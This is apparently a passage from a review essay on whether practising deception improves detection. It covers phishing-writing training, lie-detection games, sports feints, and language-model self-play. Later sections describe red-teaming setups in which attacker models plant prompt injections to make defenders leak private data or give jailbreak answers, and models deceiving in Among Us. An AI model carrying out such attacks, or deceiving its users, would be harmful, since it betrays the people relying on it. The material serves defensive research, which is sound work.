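However, the threefold ratio is based only on attacks, so it could be entirely due to trainees becoming more suspicious of all emails. If the trainees in this example had rejected 10% of genuine emails before training, and training made them 0.76 standard deviations more suspicious but no better at telling attacks from genuine emails, they would now reject 30% of genuine emails.

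The ratio is also imprecise, because the 183 people were divided between two experiments and several kinds of training. Suppose they had all taken the same test in three groups of 61, and 18 people in one group and 6 in another had fallen for the attack. Even then, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.3 to 7. Zheng and Becker describe their findings as promising and call for larger samples and tests of how long the benefit lasts.

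The result also doesn't show that the writing itself helped, since everyone who wrote phishing emails had first watched the cybercriminal video. The video explained the attack to them and probably worked as a warning too. It may also have prepared them for a different kind of email than the conventional video did. If the simulated attack was targeted, a lesson on targeted phishing would have an advantage even without the writing exercise. To separate the effect of writing from that of the video, the experiment needed a matched-exposure control, in which people watched the same video and then spent the same amount of time reading emails that other trainees had written.

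### A workshop where staff phish each other

Chen and colleagues nearly made that comparison, though they didn't set out to isolate the effect of writing. They ran a preregistered experiment with 105 employees of a European university, 35 in each of three groups. Two groups attended workshops of about 85 minutes, which began with the same 20-minute tutorial on phishing and used the same materials, including real phishing emails that had targeted the university.

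After the tutorial, one group examined real phishing emails and talked about their own experiences. The other group played hackers trying to get into the university. In teams of two to four, they discussed real phishing emails and spent the rest of a 40-minute session writing one of their own. Each team then sent its phishing email and two legitimate emails to another team, which had to identify the fake. The third group had no training.

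Between 20 and 50 days after the first questionnaire, the university's IT team sent everyone three simulated phishing emails, about a week apart. The table shows how many of the 35 people in each group reported each email, and how often people clicked the links.

| | No training | Discussion | Playing hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the "email client upgrade" email | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Reported the "data breach" email | 7 | 18 | 23 |
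| Reported the "security alerts" email | 8 | 19 | 20 |
| All reports, out of 105 emails | 18 (17%) | 47 (45%) | 47 (45%) |
| All clicks, out of 105 emails | 3 | 3 | 4 |

People who attended either workshop reported many more phishing emails than people who had no training, and these differences were significant. But people who had written a phishing email reported no more than those who had only discussed phishing, even though only the writing group had also practised picking out a fake.

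The comparison between the two workshops is also more reliable than the comparisons with the untrained group. Participants listed the times when they were free, and Chen and colleagues randomly assigned the popular times to one of the workshops. People who could only make unpopular times went into the untrained group, so they may have been busier, or different in some other way that affects how often people report emails. They also never met the researchers, who ran the workshops in person.

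Even so, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from writing phishing emails. Participants in each workshop reported an average of about 1.3 of the three emails. If individual totals had a standard deviation of about one email, the margin of error on the difference between the workshops would be about half an email per person. The margin may be wider because each workshop had only six sessions, and people in the same session probably influenced each other.

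Only ten of the 315 emails led to a click, which left little room for improvement. If playing hackers had cut clicking to a third of the level without training, the result would have been one click instead of three, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor contradicts Zheng and Becker's ratio.

Reporting is a useful outcome because one report can alert the IT team to an attack on many people. If ten employees receive the same phishing email and each decides independently, a reporting rate of 17% gives an 85% chance that at least one of them reports it, and a rate of 45% gives a chance of over 99%. But Chen and colleagues didn't count how many genuine emails people reported. They had also told all participants that simulated phishing was coming and asked them to report anything suspicious. The workshops may have made people more willing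 to report, or more suspicious, without making them better at recognising phishing.

Writing phishing emails changed how some people saw their own abilities. One participant became less confident after finding phishing emails easier to create than expected and quite hard to tell from legitimate mail. About a dozen people across both workshops lost some confidence. Bad News players, by contrast, became more confident in their judgements. Chen and colleagues suggest that discovering how hard detection is could reduce the shame of being fooled and encourage people to ask for help. The hackers' intention to seek help rose significantly more than the untrained group's, but not significantly more than the discussion group's.

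### Studies that didn't test detection

Several other studies did not measure whether writing attacks teaches people to spot them, though they seem to support the idea. *Designing an Email Attack by Analysing the Victim's Profile* (Lappas and Karampelas, 2023), by two researchers at the Hellenic Air Force Academy in Greece, describes a course with 98 participants. Each participant wrote a phishing email to a fictional person, attended a lecture on how attackers prepare, and then wrote another email. The later emails were more authentic.

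So the course made people better at phishing. Lappas and Karampelas argue from theories of active learning that it should also protect them, because knowing how attackers think "will make users more suspicious". They didn't test whether participants could recognise phishing emails written by other people, and greater suspicion wouldn't have shown that they could. An employer who ran such a course would be making staff better at phishing on the untested assumption that they would also get better at detecting it.

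*Security Awareness Training Through Experiencing the Adversarial Mindset* (2023) presents a platform that teaches people the methods attackers use to break into IT systems. An evaluation with 34 people found promising results for their motivation to follow security policies, but the memory experiments with Bad News showed that motivation is a doubtful measure of how well people detect attacks.

A larger experiment, Rajivan and Gonzalez's *Creative Persuasion* (2018), had most of what a proper test would need. The researchers paid 105 people to play phishers and write eight emails each. Another 340 people then sorted these emails and harmless ones as if managing an inbox. The researchers wanted to know what makes phishers succeed, so they never gave the writers the inbox task. If they had, and had compared the writers with people who had only read the same emails, they could have measured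 how writing phishing emails affects both hits and false alarms.

The feedback wouldn't have taught the writers much about what fools people, because no real person reacted to their emails. After each email, a simulation awarded points for how much they had changed the text and for whether a simulated victim responded. The simulation chose the response at random, with the odds of a response rising on each attempt, so writers could earn the large reward for an unconvincing email and miss it for a good one.

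The word "role-playing" is also confusing, because the role is often that of a defender. One of the inspirations for the hacker workshop was What.Hack, a game that improved people's ability to identify phishing emails in a laboratory. As Lappas and Karampelas describe it, the player checks a company's incoming mail and has 80 seconds to judge six emails. This is practice at detection, much like sorting headlines, so the game's success is not evidence that writing attacks works as training.

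### How well ordinary phishing training works

Zheng and Becker's result depends on the training they compared theirs with, so it matters how well conventional training works. Many organisations send staff simulated phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks, a practice called embedded training. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* that the resulting data are easy to misread, because only employees who have already clicked get the lesson. These employees may click more than their colleagues later even if the lesson helped. But someone who clicked once through bad luck will probably do better next time without any lesson.

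Random assignment avoids this problem. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,773 employees of a large company for 15 months. Half the employees saw a training page if they fell for a simulated email, while the other half didn't. The version of *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) that appeared a year earlier gives the totals:

| | Without the training page | With the training page |
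|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 3,087 | 3,593 |
| Dangerous actions, such as entering a password | 2,155 | 2,730 |
| People who clicked on two or more emails | 647 | 801 |

The group with access to the training page took 27% more dangerous actions. Lain and colleagues suggest that the page may have made employees wrongly believe the company's IT security would protect them. Reading the page was voluntary, so the trial tested the effect of offering it. A lesson that everybody studied might have worked better.

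Phishing training helped slightly in a trial at the University of California San Diego's hospital system, published in 2025 as *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. Researchers sent more than 19,000 employees ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months (ATD, *Cybersecurity Training Proves Ineffective*, 2026). They randomly assigned the employees to five groups. One group received no training, and the other four received generic or contextual lessons in either a static or an interactive format (Dameff, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, 2025). The engineering association IEEE (2025) puts the average difference between trained and untrained employees at about 1.7%.

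The hospital's staff also had to complete a yearly online course, which Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short* describes as a 35-to-40-minute module. ATD reports no significant relationship between having taken the course recently and falling for phishing. The comparison wasn't randomized, but it gives no sign that a longer lesson helped.

In the trial, 10% of employees clicked on a phishing link in the first month, and 56% had done so at least once by the eighth. The increase doesn't mean that employees got worse. If each employee had a constant 10% chance of clicking each month, independently of earlier months, about 57% would have clicked at least once in eight months. The 56% figure is therefore consistent with employees having learned very little.

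Training works better in some studies. Schöni et al. (2025) found that people were better at detecting phishing emails after training, especially when it was personalised. Chen and colleagues cite a study at a German organisation where 409 employees became significantly better at telling screenshots of phishing emails from genuine ones after attending tutorials. But people judging screenshots know that some are fake, while at work they have to think of phishing unprompted.

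### Judging the threefold difference

If conventional training achieves almost nothing, as the hospital trial suggests, then a course that beats it by a factor of nearly three cuts successful attacks by roughly two-thirds compared with no training. The hospital's lessons prevented only about one failure in six, even if the 1.7% means 1.7 percentage points off a failure rate of 10%. And if Zheng and Becker's conventional video did harm, as the training page in the 15-month trial may have, part of their ratio reflects that harm rather than the benefit of the course they compared it with.

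Nobody in the field trials wrote a phishing email, so the trials don't refute Zheng and Becker. Writing one takes effort and is harder to skip than a web page. But small experiments with striking results usually overestimate the effect, and the only comparison of writing with an equally long discussion found no difference in reporting. The benefit in ordinary office work is probably well below threefold, and most of it may come from spending an hour on real examples with colleagues.

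One medium-sized employer could check the threefold claim. If 10% of staff fall for a typical simulated email, about 220 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a two-thirds reduction. Detecting a drop of 1.7 percentage points would take about 4,500 people per group. The employer would also have to count how many genuine emails each group ignored or reported.

Including a group that gets only a reminder would help. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), another field study of embedded training, distinguishes the content of a lesson from the nudge that comes with it. A notice threatening consequences for clicking reminds people about phishing but doesn't teach them what to look for. A phishing-writing workshop is a memorable reminder too, and might improve behaviour for a while even if nobody learned anything from the writing.

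The training would also need to be repeated to maintain any benefit. Chen and colleagues, citing a 2020 review by Jampen and colleagues, say the effects of phishing training last five months at most. Their own workshops were followed by more reporting three to seven weeks later, but they didn't test anyone after that. If a hospital system with 19,500 employees put everyone through an 85-minute workshop, each round would take over 27,000 hours of staff time, and it might need more than two rounds a year. Lain and colleagues had more success with a short warning at the top of suspicious emails, which takes much less staff time. The warning made employees less likely to fall for the emails, and a longer one that listed the reasons for suspicion worked no better.

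## Whether good deceivers are good detectors

Courses that have staff write phishing emails are based on the idea that skill at deceiving carries over to detecting. If it does, people who deceive well should also tend to detect well, and training either skill should improve the other. The second prediction is a stronger claim, because two skills can be correlated even if training one doesn't improve the other.

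### Liars as lie detectors

Wright, Berry and Bird (2012), in *You can’t kid a kidder*, measured how well the same people could lie and detect lies. They put 51 adults who didn't know one another into groups of five or six. Everyone first gave their opinion on ten topics, such as whether to ban smoking in public places. They then played a game in which one person each round turned over a card with a topic and an instruction to lie or tell the truth. That person argued for their real opinion or its opposite for about 20 seconds, and the others marked the statement true or false. Everyone played both roles, with a £50 prize for the most credible speaker and another for the most accurate judge.

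Wright and colleagues calculated d′ for each role. A judge's d′ measures how well that person could tell lies from truths. A speaker's d′ measures how well the rest of the group could tell the speaker's lies from truths, so a good liar has a low one. The two scores correlated at −0.348, which means that better judges tended to tell lies that were harder to spot. They suggested that a "deception-general" ability underlies both skills. Neither skill was related to empathy, to emotional ability or, among the 31 people who took an IQ test, to IQ.

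This is a moderate correlation that accounts for about 12% of the variation between people, and its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.08 to −0.57. The reported p-value of .006 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .012. Each judgement counted towards both the judge's score and the speaker's, so the scores weren't fully independent and the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. The average judge got 54.1% right, which is typical of lie detection experiments, and even someone one standard deviation above the average got only about 63%.

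Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015), in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, repeated the game with 75 people and found a stronger correlation of −0.471. The average judge got only 51.5% right, which was not significantly better than guessing, but a correlation is still possible if some people do better than chance and others do worse. Each person judged 64 statements, so luck alone would give the judges' d′ scores a standard deviation of about 0.3, and the actual figure was 0.5. Luck therefore doesn't seem to explain all the variation between judges, but some of them must have misread the signs and trusted lies more than truths.

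The speakers' scores are also ambiguous, because each score is based on comparing a person's lies with their truths. Someone whose honest opinions sound unconvincing can score as well as someone whose lies sound sincere.

Other researchers have not found the link. Two older studies, by DePaulo and Rosenthal and by Manstead, Wagner and MacDonald, found no relationship between skill at lying and skill at detecting lies, though neither used live interaction. Geis and Moon found that people who scored high on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for gain, lied better than low scorers but were no better at detecting lies. Wright, Berry and Bird acknowledged in *Deceptively simple* (2013) that other laboratories had yet to test their result, and the 2015 replication came from their own laboratory.

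### Why the correlation doesn't show that lying teaches detection

Wright and colleagues tentatively suggest that everyday practice gives some people a better model of how deception works, which they use both to deceive and to detect deception. But a person who pays close attention to others might become good at both without either skill helping the other. Someone who badly wanted the £50 might also have tried harder in both roles.

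Being good at detecting lies could also make people better at lying. A speaker who reads faces well can notice that a listener is doubtful and adjust what they are saying mid-sentence. That would help only in front of a live audience, which might also explain why the older studies found no link between the two skills.

The 2015 data are weak evidence against the idea that practice at lying improves detection. People who considered lying more acceptable told lies that were harder to spot (r = −0.245), and Wright and colleagues suggest that these people may lie more often and so get more practice. If that practice improved detection, they should also have been better judges, but the correlation between acceptance of lying and skill at judging was almost zero (−0.022). The evidence is weak because acceptance is a rough guide to how often someone lies, and with 75 people the margin of error is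 about ±0.23.

In the first experiment, some participants also made 10 statements and others 20, and the longer version didn't improve performance. But five more lies add very little practice for people who have been lying since childhood.

None of these studies trained anyone, so none compared people who practised lying with a control group that heard the same lies. Sports researchers have come closer to this design.

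### Throwing a fake and reading one

In handball, basketball and rugby, attackers use fakes to send defenders the wrong way. A popular explanation of how defenders see through them is common-coding theory, which Prinz set out in 1997. It holds that the brain uses shared representations for performing an action and for perceiving it, so learning to do something should make a person better at recognising it. *Expertise and Deceptive Movements in Sport* (Raffan, Mann and Savelsbergh, 2024) says that if the theory is true, players could learn to see through a fake by practising it.

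In *Detecting deception in a bluffing body* (2009), Sebanz and Shiffrar asked basketball players and novices to tell real passes from fake ones. The two groups did about equally well when they had only the thrower's posture to judge from, but only the experienced players could detect a fake from movement alone. However, people who have made many fake passes have usually watched many too, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two kinds of experience.

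Handball offers a way to separate experience of deceiving from experience of detecting deception, because goalkeepers face penalty throws constantly but rarely take them. The review *How to Trick Your Opponent* (2017) describes two studies that used this. In 2009, Cañal-Bruland and Schmidt showed videos of real and fake penalty throws to 50 skilled field players, 25 skilled goalkeepers and 50 novices. Both skilled groups were more accurate than the novices, and they did not differ from each other. In 2010, Cañal-Bruland and colleagues tested 26 field players, 19 goalkeepers and 20 novices with videos filmed from the front and from the side, and again found no difference between field players and goalkeepers.

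These results suggest that watching is enough, but the players were not assigned to their positions, and their exposure to penalties was not matched. Goalkeepers probably see more penalties than field players do and find out at once whether they guessed right, so the field players may have needed their throwing experience to keep up. The samples are also small. The margin of error on the difference is about half a standard deviation in the first study and slightly more in the second, so the studies could have missed a moderate benefit from throwing.

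The first study also measured bias separately from skill. Goalkeepers were biased towards calling throws fake, while field players showed no such bias. Raffan and colleagues report the explanation for this that goalkeepers have learned how common fakes are at penalties.

Experience doesn't always protect people against fakes. *Influence of sport expertise in facilitating and inhibiting the recognition* describes a boxing study in which participants moved a joystick in response to punches and openings on video and were supposed to ignore feints. Experts responded to 47% of the feints, intermediate boxers to 30% and beginners to 23%. The task measured how well participants could keep from reacting to feints more than how well they could detect them, since an expert may react to the start of a punch before having time to judge whether it is real.

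Two rugby experiments tested whether players who are good at a fake are also good at reading it. In the first, reported in *Skilled deceivers are better action perceivers and vice versa* (Raffan, Mann and Savelsbergh, 2023), 14 skilled players ran towards a camera, sometimes with a deceptive side-step. Eight other players watched the videos, which stopped early, and predicted which way each runner would go. The researchers used these predictions to divide the runners into better and worse deceivers, then gave the runners a similar test. The better deceivers were better at predicting highly deceptive runs and at telling deceptive from honest runs by the most deceptive player. This matches the result of the lying game, but the experiment tested only 14 runners, and the advantage appeared in the hardest cases.

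In *You can't con a conman* (Raffan, Mann and Savelsbergh, 2024), 18 players watched videos of their own runs, made six months earlier, and predicted the outcomes. Although they had produced those exact fakes, they did no better than eight others who watched the same videos. The researchers suggest that skilled players have seen so many side-steps that any advantage from having performed them disappears. If that is right, producing fakes may help beginners more than experts.

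### Random assignment to doing or watching

Experiments that train people give firmer evidence, though the best ones use ordinary throws and serves instead of fakes. In *Long- and short-term plastic modeling of action prediction abilities in volleyball* (2011), researchers assigned adolescents to practise floating serves or to observe them. Those who practised became better at using the server's body movements to predict where the ball would go, while those who observed improved only at reading the ball's flight.

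Mulligan and Hodges (2014), in *Throwing in the dark*, separated producing an action from seeing it. The laboratory's account, *How practice without vision aids later seeing and predicting*, describes four groups. One practised throwing darts normally, another practised without being able to see the throw or the dart's flight, a third watched the practice, and a fourth had no training. Before and after the training, everyone watched a video of the start of someone else's throw and predicted whether the dart would land at the top, middle or bottom of the board. Both throwing groups improved. A summary by Your Therapy Source adds that the only feedback for the group that threw without seeing was where each dart had landed, and that the watchers and the untrained group did not improve.

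This is the clearest evidence so far that producing something can teach a person to read it in others. Visual exposure can't explain why the people who couldn't see improved.

Watching can also improve prediction if people learn to match the beginning of a throw to where the dart lands. A later experiment, *Evidence for dual mechanisms of action prediction dependent on acquired visual-motor experiences*, replaced passive watching with this kind of perceptual training, and people improved, as did those who practised throwing. The watchers in the 2014 experiment may therefore have failed to improve because nobody asked them to predict anything. Mulligan, Scott and Hodges (2025), in *Evidence for the dominance of visual-perceptual mechanisms of action prediction*, gave people visual and motor practice separately and in sequence, and concluded that the visual mechanisms dominate.

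Two experiments used only video to train people to read deceptive movements, with different results. Alsharji and Wade gave 14 handball goalkeepers seven 20-minute sessions with edited videos of real and fake penalties, some of which had an arrow showing where the throw would go. These goalkeepers became better at predicting throws, while another 14 who watched unedited match footage did not. Güldenpenning and colleagues gave 16 beginners in beach volleyball two 25-minute video sessions, but the beginners became no better at recognising disguised shots. The researchers concluded that players probably learn this by playing, but they had no group that learned to perform the shots.

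Experiments with random assignment support the idea that physically practising an ordinary action can make people better at reading it. The evidence that producing fakes helps people detect them comes from comparisons of people who already had the skill, and those comparisons conflict. Applying the darts findings to phishing is also a large step, because common-coding theory concerns the body. A thrower can feel how an arm movement sends a dart high or low, but someone writing a fake email gets no comparable sensation.

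### Language models in games of deception

Researchers can measure both skills in language models by having them play social-deduction games, in which some players have secret roles. Among Us is a common choice. Most players are Crewmates, who have to complete tasks on a map, and a few are Impostors, who try to kill the Crewmates without being caught (*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). In meetings, the players discuss their suspicions and vote to eject someone. The same model can play an Impostor in one game and a Crewmate in the next, so the game resembles the one Wright and colleagues designed for people.

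In 2025, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso compared a range of models in a text version of Among Us. They found that models trained with reinforcement learning were comparatively much better at producing deception than at detecting it, which shows that the two skills don't have to improve together. But these were existing models that differed in many ways, and nobody trained them specifically to deceive, so the study doesn't show how practice at deception would affect detection.

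A Crewmate's success also depends on how well the Impostors lie, so if a new model plays only against copies of itself and improves equally in both roles, its win rates may not change. The scores would be comparable only if every model faced the same opponents. Even then, the two roles may not be equally hard, and an Impostor can win by moving cleverly without saying anything false.

Differences in general ability could also make deceiving and detecting correlate across models, even if neither skill contributes to the other. According to *Lies We Can See* (2026), a 2023 study by O'Gara of a similar game, Hoodwinked, found that stronger models deceive better, mainly because they argue more persuasively. Stronger models may also reason better about other players' stories. Wright and colleagues were able to check for a link with IQ. A study of models would need a similar check, such as comparing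 models that perform equally well on other tasks.

*Lies We Can See* reports that Milkowski and Weninger (2026) found models deceiving mostly through equivocation (vague or evasive statements) and less often through outright lies. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses 6,464 statements from Among Us to test probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, but it excludes statements that misled without asserting anything false. A detector can do well on such a test and still miss the kind of deception that Milkowski and Weninger found to be most common.

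Crewmates in the same data set rarely lie, so that role gives a model little practice at lying. The researchers had to produce all 1,616 examples of a lying Crewmate by replaying situations with an added instruction to assert a particular falsehood. *Lies We Can See* moves the game into a three-dimensional world, where models can also deceive by how they move. None of this work gives a model practice in one role and then tests it in the other.

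### Solving problems and checking solutions

More direct evidence about training comes from mathematics, where a model can either write a solution or judge whether a given one is right. Models' abilities at the two tasks have long seemed to differ. In 2023, West and colleagues described a "generative AI paradox", in which models could outperform people at producing content but do worse than people on tests of understanding it. Success at generation was also less closely correlated with success at understanding in models than in people.

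Since then, developers have trained models by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program can check. Some of these models began to check their own reasoning without being told to, though later analyses suggested that many of the apparent checks had little effect on the final answer. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether training a model to solve problems makes it better at checking answers, and whether the reverse is true.

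The researchers used three versions of the model Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. One copy of each learned to solve problems and received a reward for every correct answer. Another learned to check solutions. It wrote the solutions itself and a program marked them as right or wrong, but it received a reward only for judging them correctly. The researchers gave it equal numbers of right and wrong solutions so that it couldn't succeed by always giving the same verdict. Both kinds of training lasted 1,000 steps.

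All the models then judged solutions written by a different model, and the trained ones also attempted six sets of mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements and the average percentage of problems solved.

| Model size | Checking, before training | Checking, trained to solve | Checking, trained to check | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
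| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

Learning to solve problems had almost no effect on checking in the smallest model, made it worse in the middle one and improved it in the largest. Learning to check improved checking in all three, and the models trained to check solved about as many problems as those trained to solve. Learning to check therefore improved solving more reliably than learning to solve improved checking. A course that teaches attack writing to improve detection depends on the less reliable direction of transfer.

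Both copies wrote solutions, so the experiment mainly compares two kinds of feedback. The copy that got feedback on its judgements became a better judge, while the copy that got feedback on its solutions improved at judging only sometimes. People who sorted headlines similarly learned from corrections to their judgements.

The paper's summary overstates the asymmetry. In the largest model, learning to solve improved checking by 4.4 points, nearly as much as learning to check did (5.0). The smallest model may have learned too little from training to solve for anything to transfer. When scored on its most common answer over several attempts at each problem, it rose only from 52.2% to 54.2% on one set of problems after that training, and to 55.2% after training to check. With just three models, a fall of 4.6 points in one and a rise of 4.4 in another don't establish a trend with size. Chen,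 Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested larger models, and the strongest models of 2026 are far more capable than these.

The percentages also reflect both skill and bias. Before training, the smallest model judged fewer than half the solutions correctly, so it may have heavily favoured one verdict. Practice with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions could have corrected that without making the model much better at telling them apart. But another test suggests that skill did improve. The researchers gave models 1,545 problems with partly completed reasoning that contained deliberate mistakes. The model trained to check recovered from the mistakes significantly more often than the untrained model and the one trained to solve.

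Models trained alternately to solve and to check problems solved 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% of them, from the smallest model to the largest. At each size, this was more than a model trained only to solve. This suggests that a model can learn both skills with the same weights without either harming the other, at least when both serve the same goal.

In mathematics, solving and checking serve the same goal, which may be why checking helps with solving. To judge a solution, a model can work through the problem itself, so practice at checking includes practice at solving. Detecting a phishing email doesn't require writing one. The models trained to solve were also rewarded for being right, whereas an attacker is rewarded for making something false or harmful pass as genuine. A closer test would reward a model for wrong solutions that look right and measure whether it became better at finding other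 models' mistakes.

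## Self-play between attacker and defender models

In self-play on safety, the attacker earns its reward by getting the defender to misbehave. This resembles writing a phishing email much more than solving a mathematics problem does. Some developers use a separate model for each role, and others train one model to play both.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find prompt injections that work on other models. Security specialists call this kind of testing red teaming. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its attack training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. It trained against a varied group of defender models, which learned at the same time. Each round has six steps:

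1. The training program picks a task, such as answering a question from a company's files, and a defender model to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as a web page, an email or a file. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak private data.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, sees what happened and revises it. These trial runs don't count towards either model's reward.
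4. The attacker submits a final attack. Automatic checks confirm that it changes only what a real outsider could change, and an invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieved its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Training then adjusts the weights of both models.

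A defender that ignored every email and web page would resist all attacks but fail most of its tasks, so the rewards discourage it from distrusting everything it reads. OpenAI also trained GPT-Red on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it would normally refuse. In this training, the attacker tries to elicit an answer as close as possible to a maximally harmful one, and the defender tries to give an answer as far from it as possible.

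Attacks were more varied when the attacker faced more defenders. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks and repeated it. With many defenders, each robust to different things, it had to probe for the weaknesses of the one it faced. In one run, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine defenders whose weights were frozen, and attacks that beat one of them didn't always work on the other eight. Since those nine never changed, differences between defenders must be enough to produce some variety. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) describes a similar result, in which an attacker trained against several defenders succeeded more often against each of the three test models than one trained against a single defender.

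OpenAI also tested whether the attacker needs to learn, in smaller experiments. Some defenders trained against a frozen model with written instructions to attack, some against a frozen model that could also try out and revise its attacks, and some against an attacker that learned through self-play. Defenders that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust on held-out tests. Training only the attacker worked badly. OpenAI reports, without showing the data, that these attackers did well mainly against the defender they had trained on and were more likely to repeat themselves.

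The defenders in these experiments differed in the attacks they saw, so the results show that a defender learns more from attacks that keep adapting to it. The equivalent for a company training staff to spot phishing would be better phishing emails, which the staff don't have to write themselves.

### How well GPT-5.6 resists attacks

OpenAI then used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. It measured how often each attack succeeded against a defender model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one data set from each general type of task and all agentic coding tasks, in which a model edits files and runs programs. During training, the share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted rose above 50% on these held-out tests and reached 89% on the test where it did best. Grading errors and ambiguous tasks make a score of 100% impossible on some tests,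 so part of the shortfall isn't due to a weakness in the model.

In a new test, GPT-Red attacked a series of OpenAI's models in scenarios from a 2025 public competition, and was allowed to try out its attacks first. It succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. OpenAI also replayed attacks that people had written for the competition. After staff corrected one grading error, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had resisted all of them.

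The perfect score comes from an easy test, because the people who wrote those attacks had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could adapt, but GPT-5.6 had already trained on its attacks. A harder test would give skilled people who had never worked with either model time to break GPT-5.6. OpenAI cautions that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't try. A 4% success rate is low for a single attempt, but if attempts succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 17 tries.

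GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. But GPT-5.6 is a newer model that also had other training, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from GPT-Red.

GPT-5.6 wrote none of the attacks it trained on, so its success is not evidence that writing attacks helps. The tests also measure whether it resists attacks, not whether it flags them, so they don't show how well it would work as a monitor.

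GPT-Red itself would be a more interesting test subject, because it started with GPT-5.5's weights and then practised attacking extensively. If that practice improves defence, GPT-Red should resist or recognise other attackers' injections better than GPT-5.5 does. OpenAI's main evaluations compare the two models only as attackers.

### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

In Liu and colleagues' system, Self-RedTeam, the attacker and defender share weights. Training starts from 26,000 plain requests, half harmful and half harmless. The model rewrites half of them as the attacker and answers all of them as the defender. A separate classifier judges whether each request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether it is a refusal. The defender earns rewards for avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker earns rewards when the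 defender fails at any of these. The attacker also earns a reward for keeping the request's original intent, which stops it from winning by turning harmless requests into harmful ones.

Liu and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of this game, the defender gives a safe answer to every possible prompt at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

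The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an unsafe answer gives the defender a reward of −1, a safe answer gives at least 0, and a refusal always counts as safe. If some prompt still got an unsafe answer at equilibrium, the attacker could send that prompt every time, so the attacker's best strategy must hold the defender's average reward to −1. But the defender could raise its reward to at least 0 by refusing every prompt. It would therefore have a reason to change strategy, so this could not be an equilibrium.

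As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem doesn't show that training ever reaches an equilibrium. "Safe" also means only that the reward model scores the answer as safe. The actual training adds rewards for things like formatting, which Liu and colleagues treat as limits on the strategies each player may use. Under that reading, the guarantee covers only attackers who stay within those limits.

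The theorem also has a gap for defenders that answer at random. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that it guarantees safety only on average. A defender could occasionally give an unsafe answer to a prompt if its other answers to that prompt scored high enough to make up for it. They use a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must give the best available answer to each prompt separately. Refusing always scores higher than an unsafe answer, so the defender never gives an unsafe one.

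A defender that refuses everything is safe but useless. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that this strategy can also be an equilibrium, if the attacker sends only prompts for which no helpful answer earns a positive reward. In practice, Self-RedTeam penalises refusals of harmless requests, so the objection applies more to the theorem than to the system.

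The proof also gives no reason to share weights between the roles. It assumes the attacker can change strategy while the defender stays fixed, which is easier to arrange with two models than with one.

### Better discrimination or more refusals

Self-RedTeam made all the models in the study safer. On a test of disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 37.2% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and from 67.5% to 21.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The Qwen model still answered 96.9% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 99.2% before training.

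Liu and colleagues then compared self-play with "defender-only" training, in which the model never attacks. In all five models they tested, attacks succeeded less often after self-play, but the models also answered a smaller share of harmless requests. Counting blocked attacks as hits and unanswered harmless requests as false alarms gives a d′ for each model. The table covers the versions that were also trained on ordinary conversations to keep their answers useful.

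| Model | Attack success, defender-only | Attack success, self-play | Harmless requests answered, defender-only | Harmless requests answered, self-play | d′, defender-only | d′, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 65.5% | 53.9% | 98.5% | 96.6% | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 56.6% | 48.9% | 99.2% | 97.9% | 2.24 | 2.06 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.5% | 37.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 2.24 | 2.19 |
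| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 25.9% | 21.4% | 94.1% | 93.6% | 2.21 | 2.31 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, with its refusals removed beforehand | 43.2% | 24.0% | 89.4% | 80.6% | 1.42 | 1.57 |

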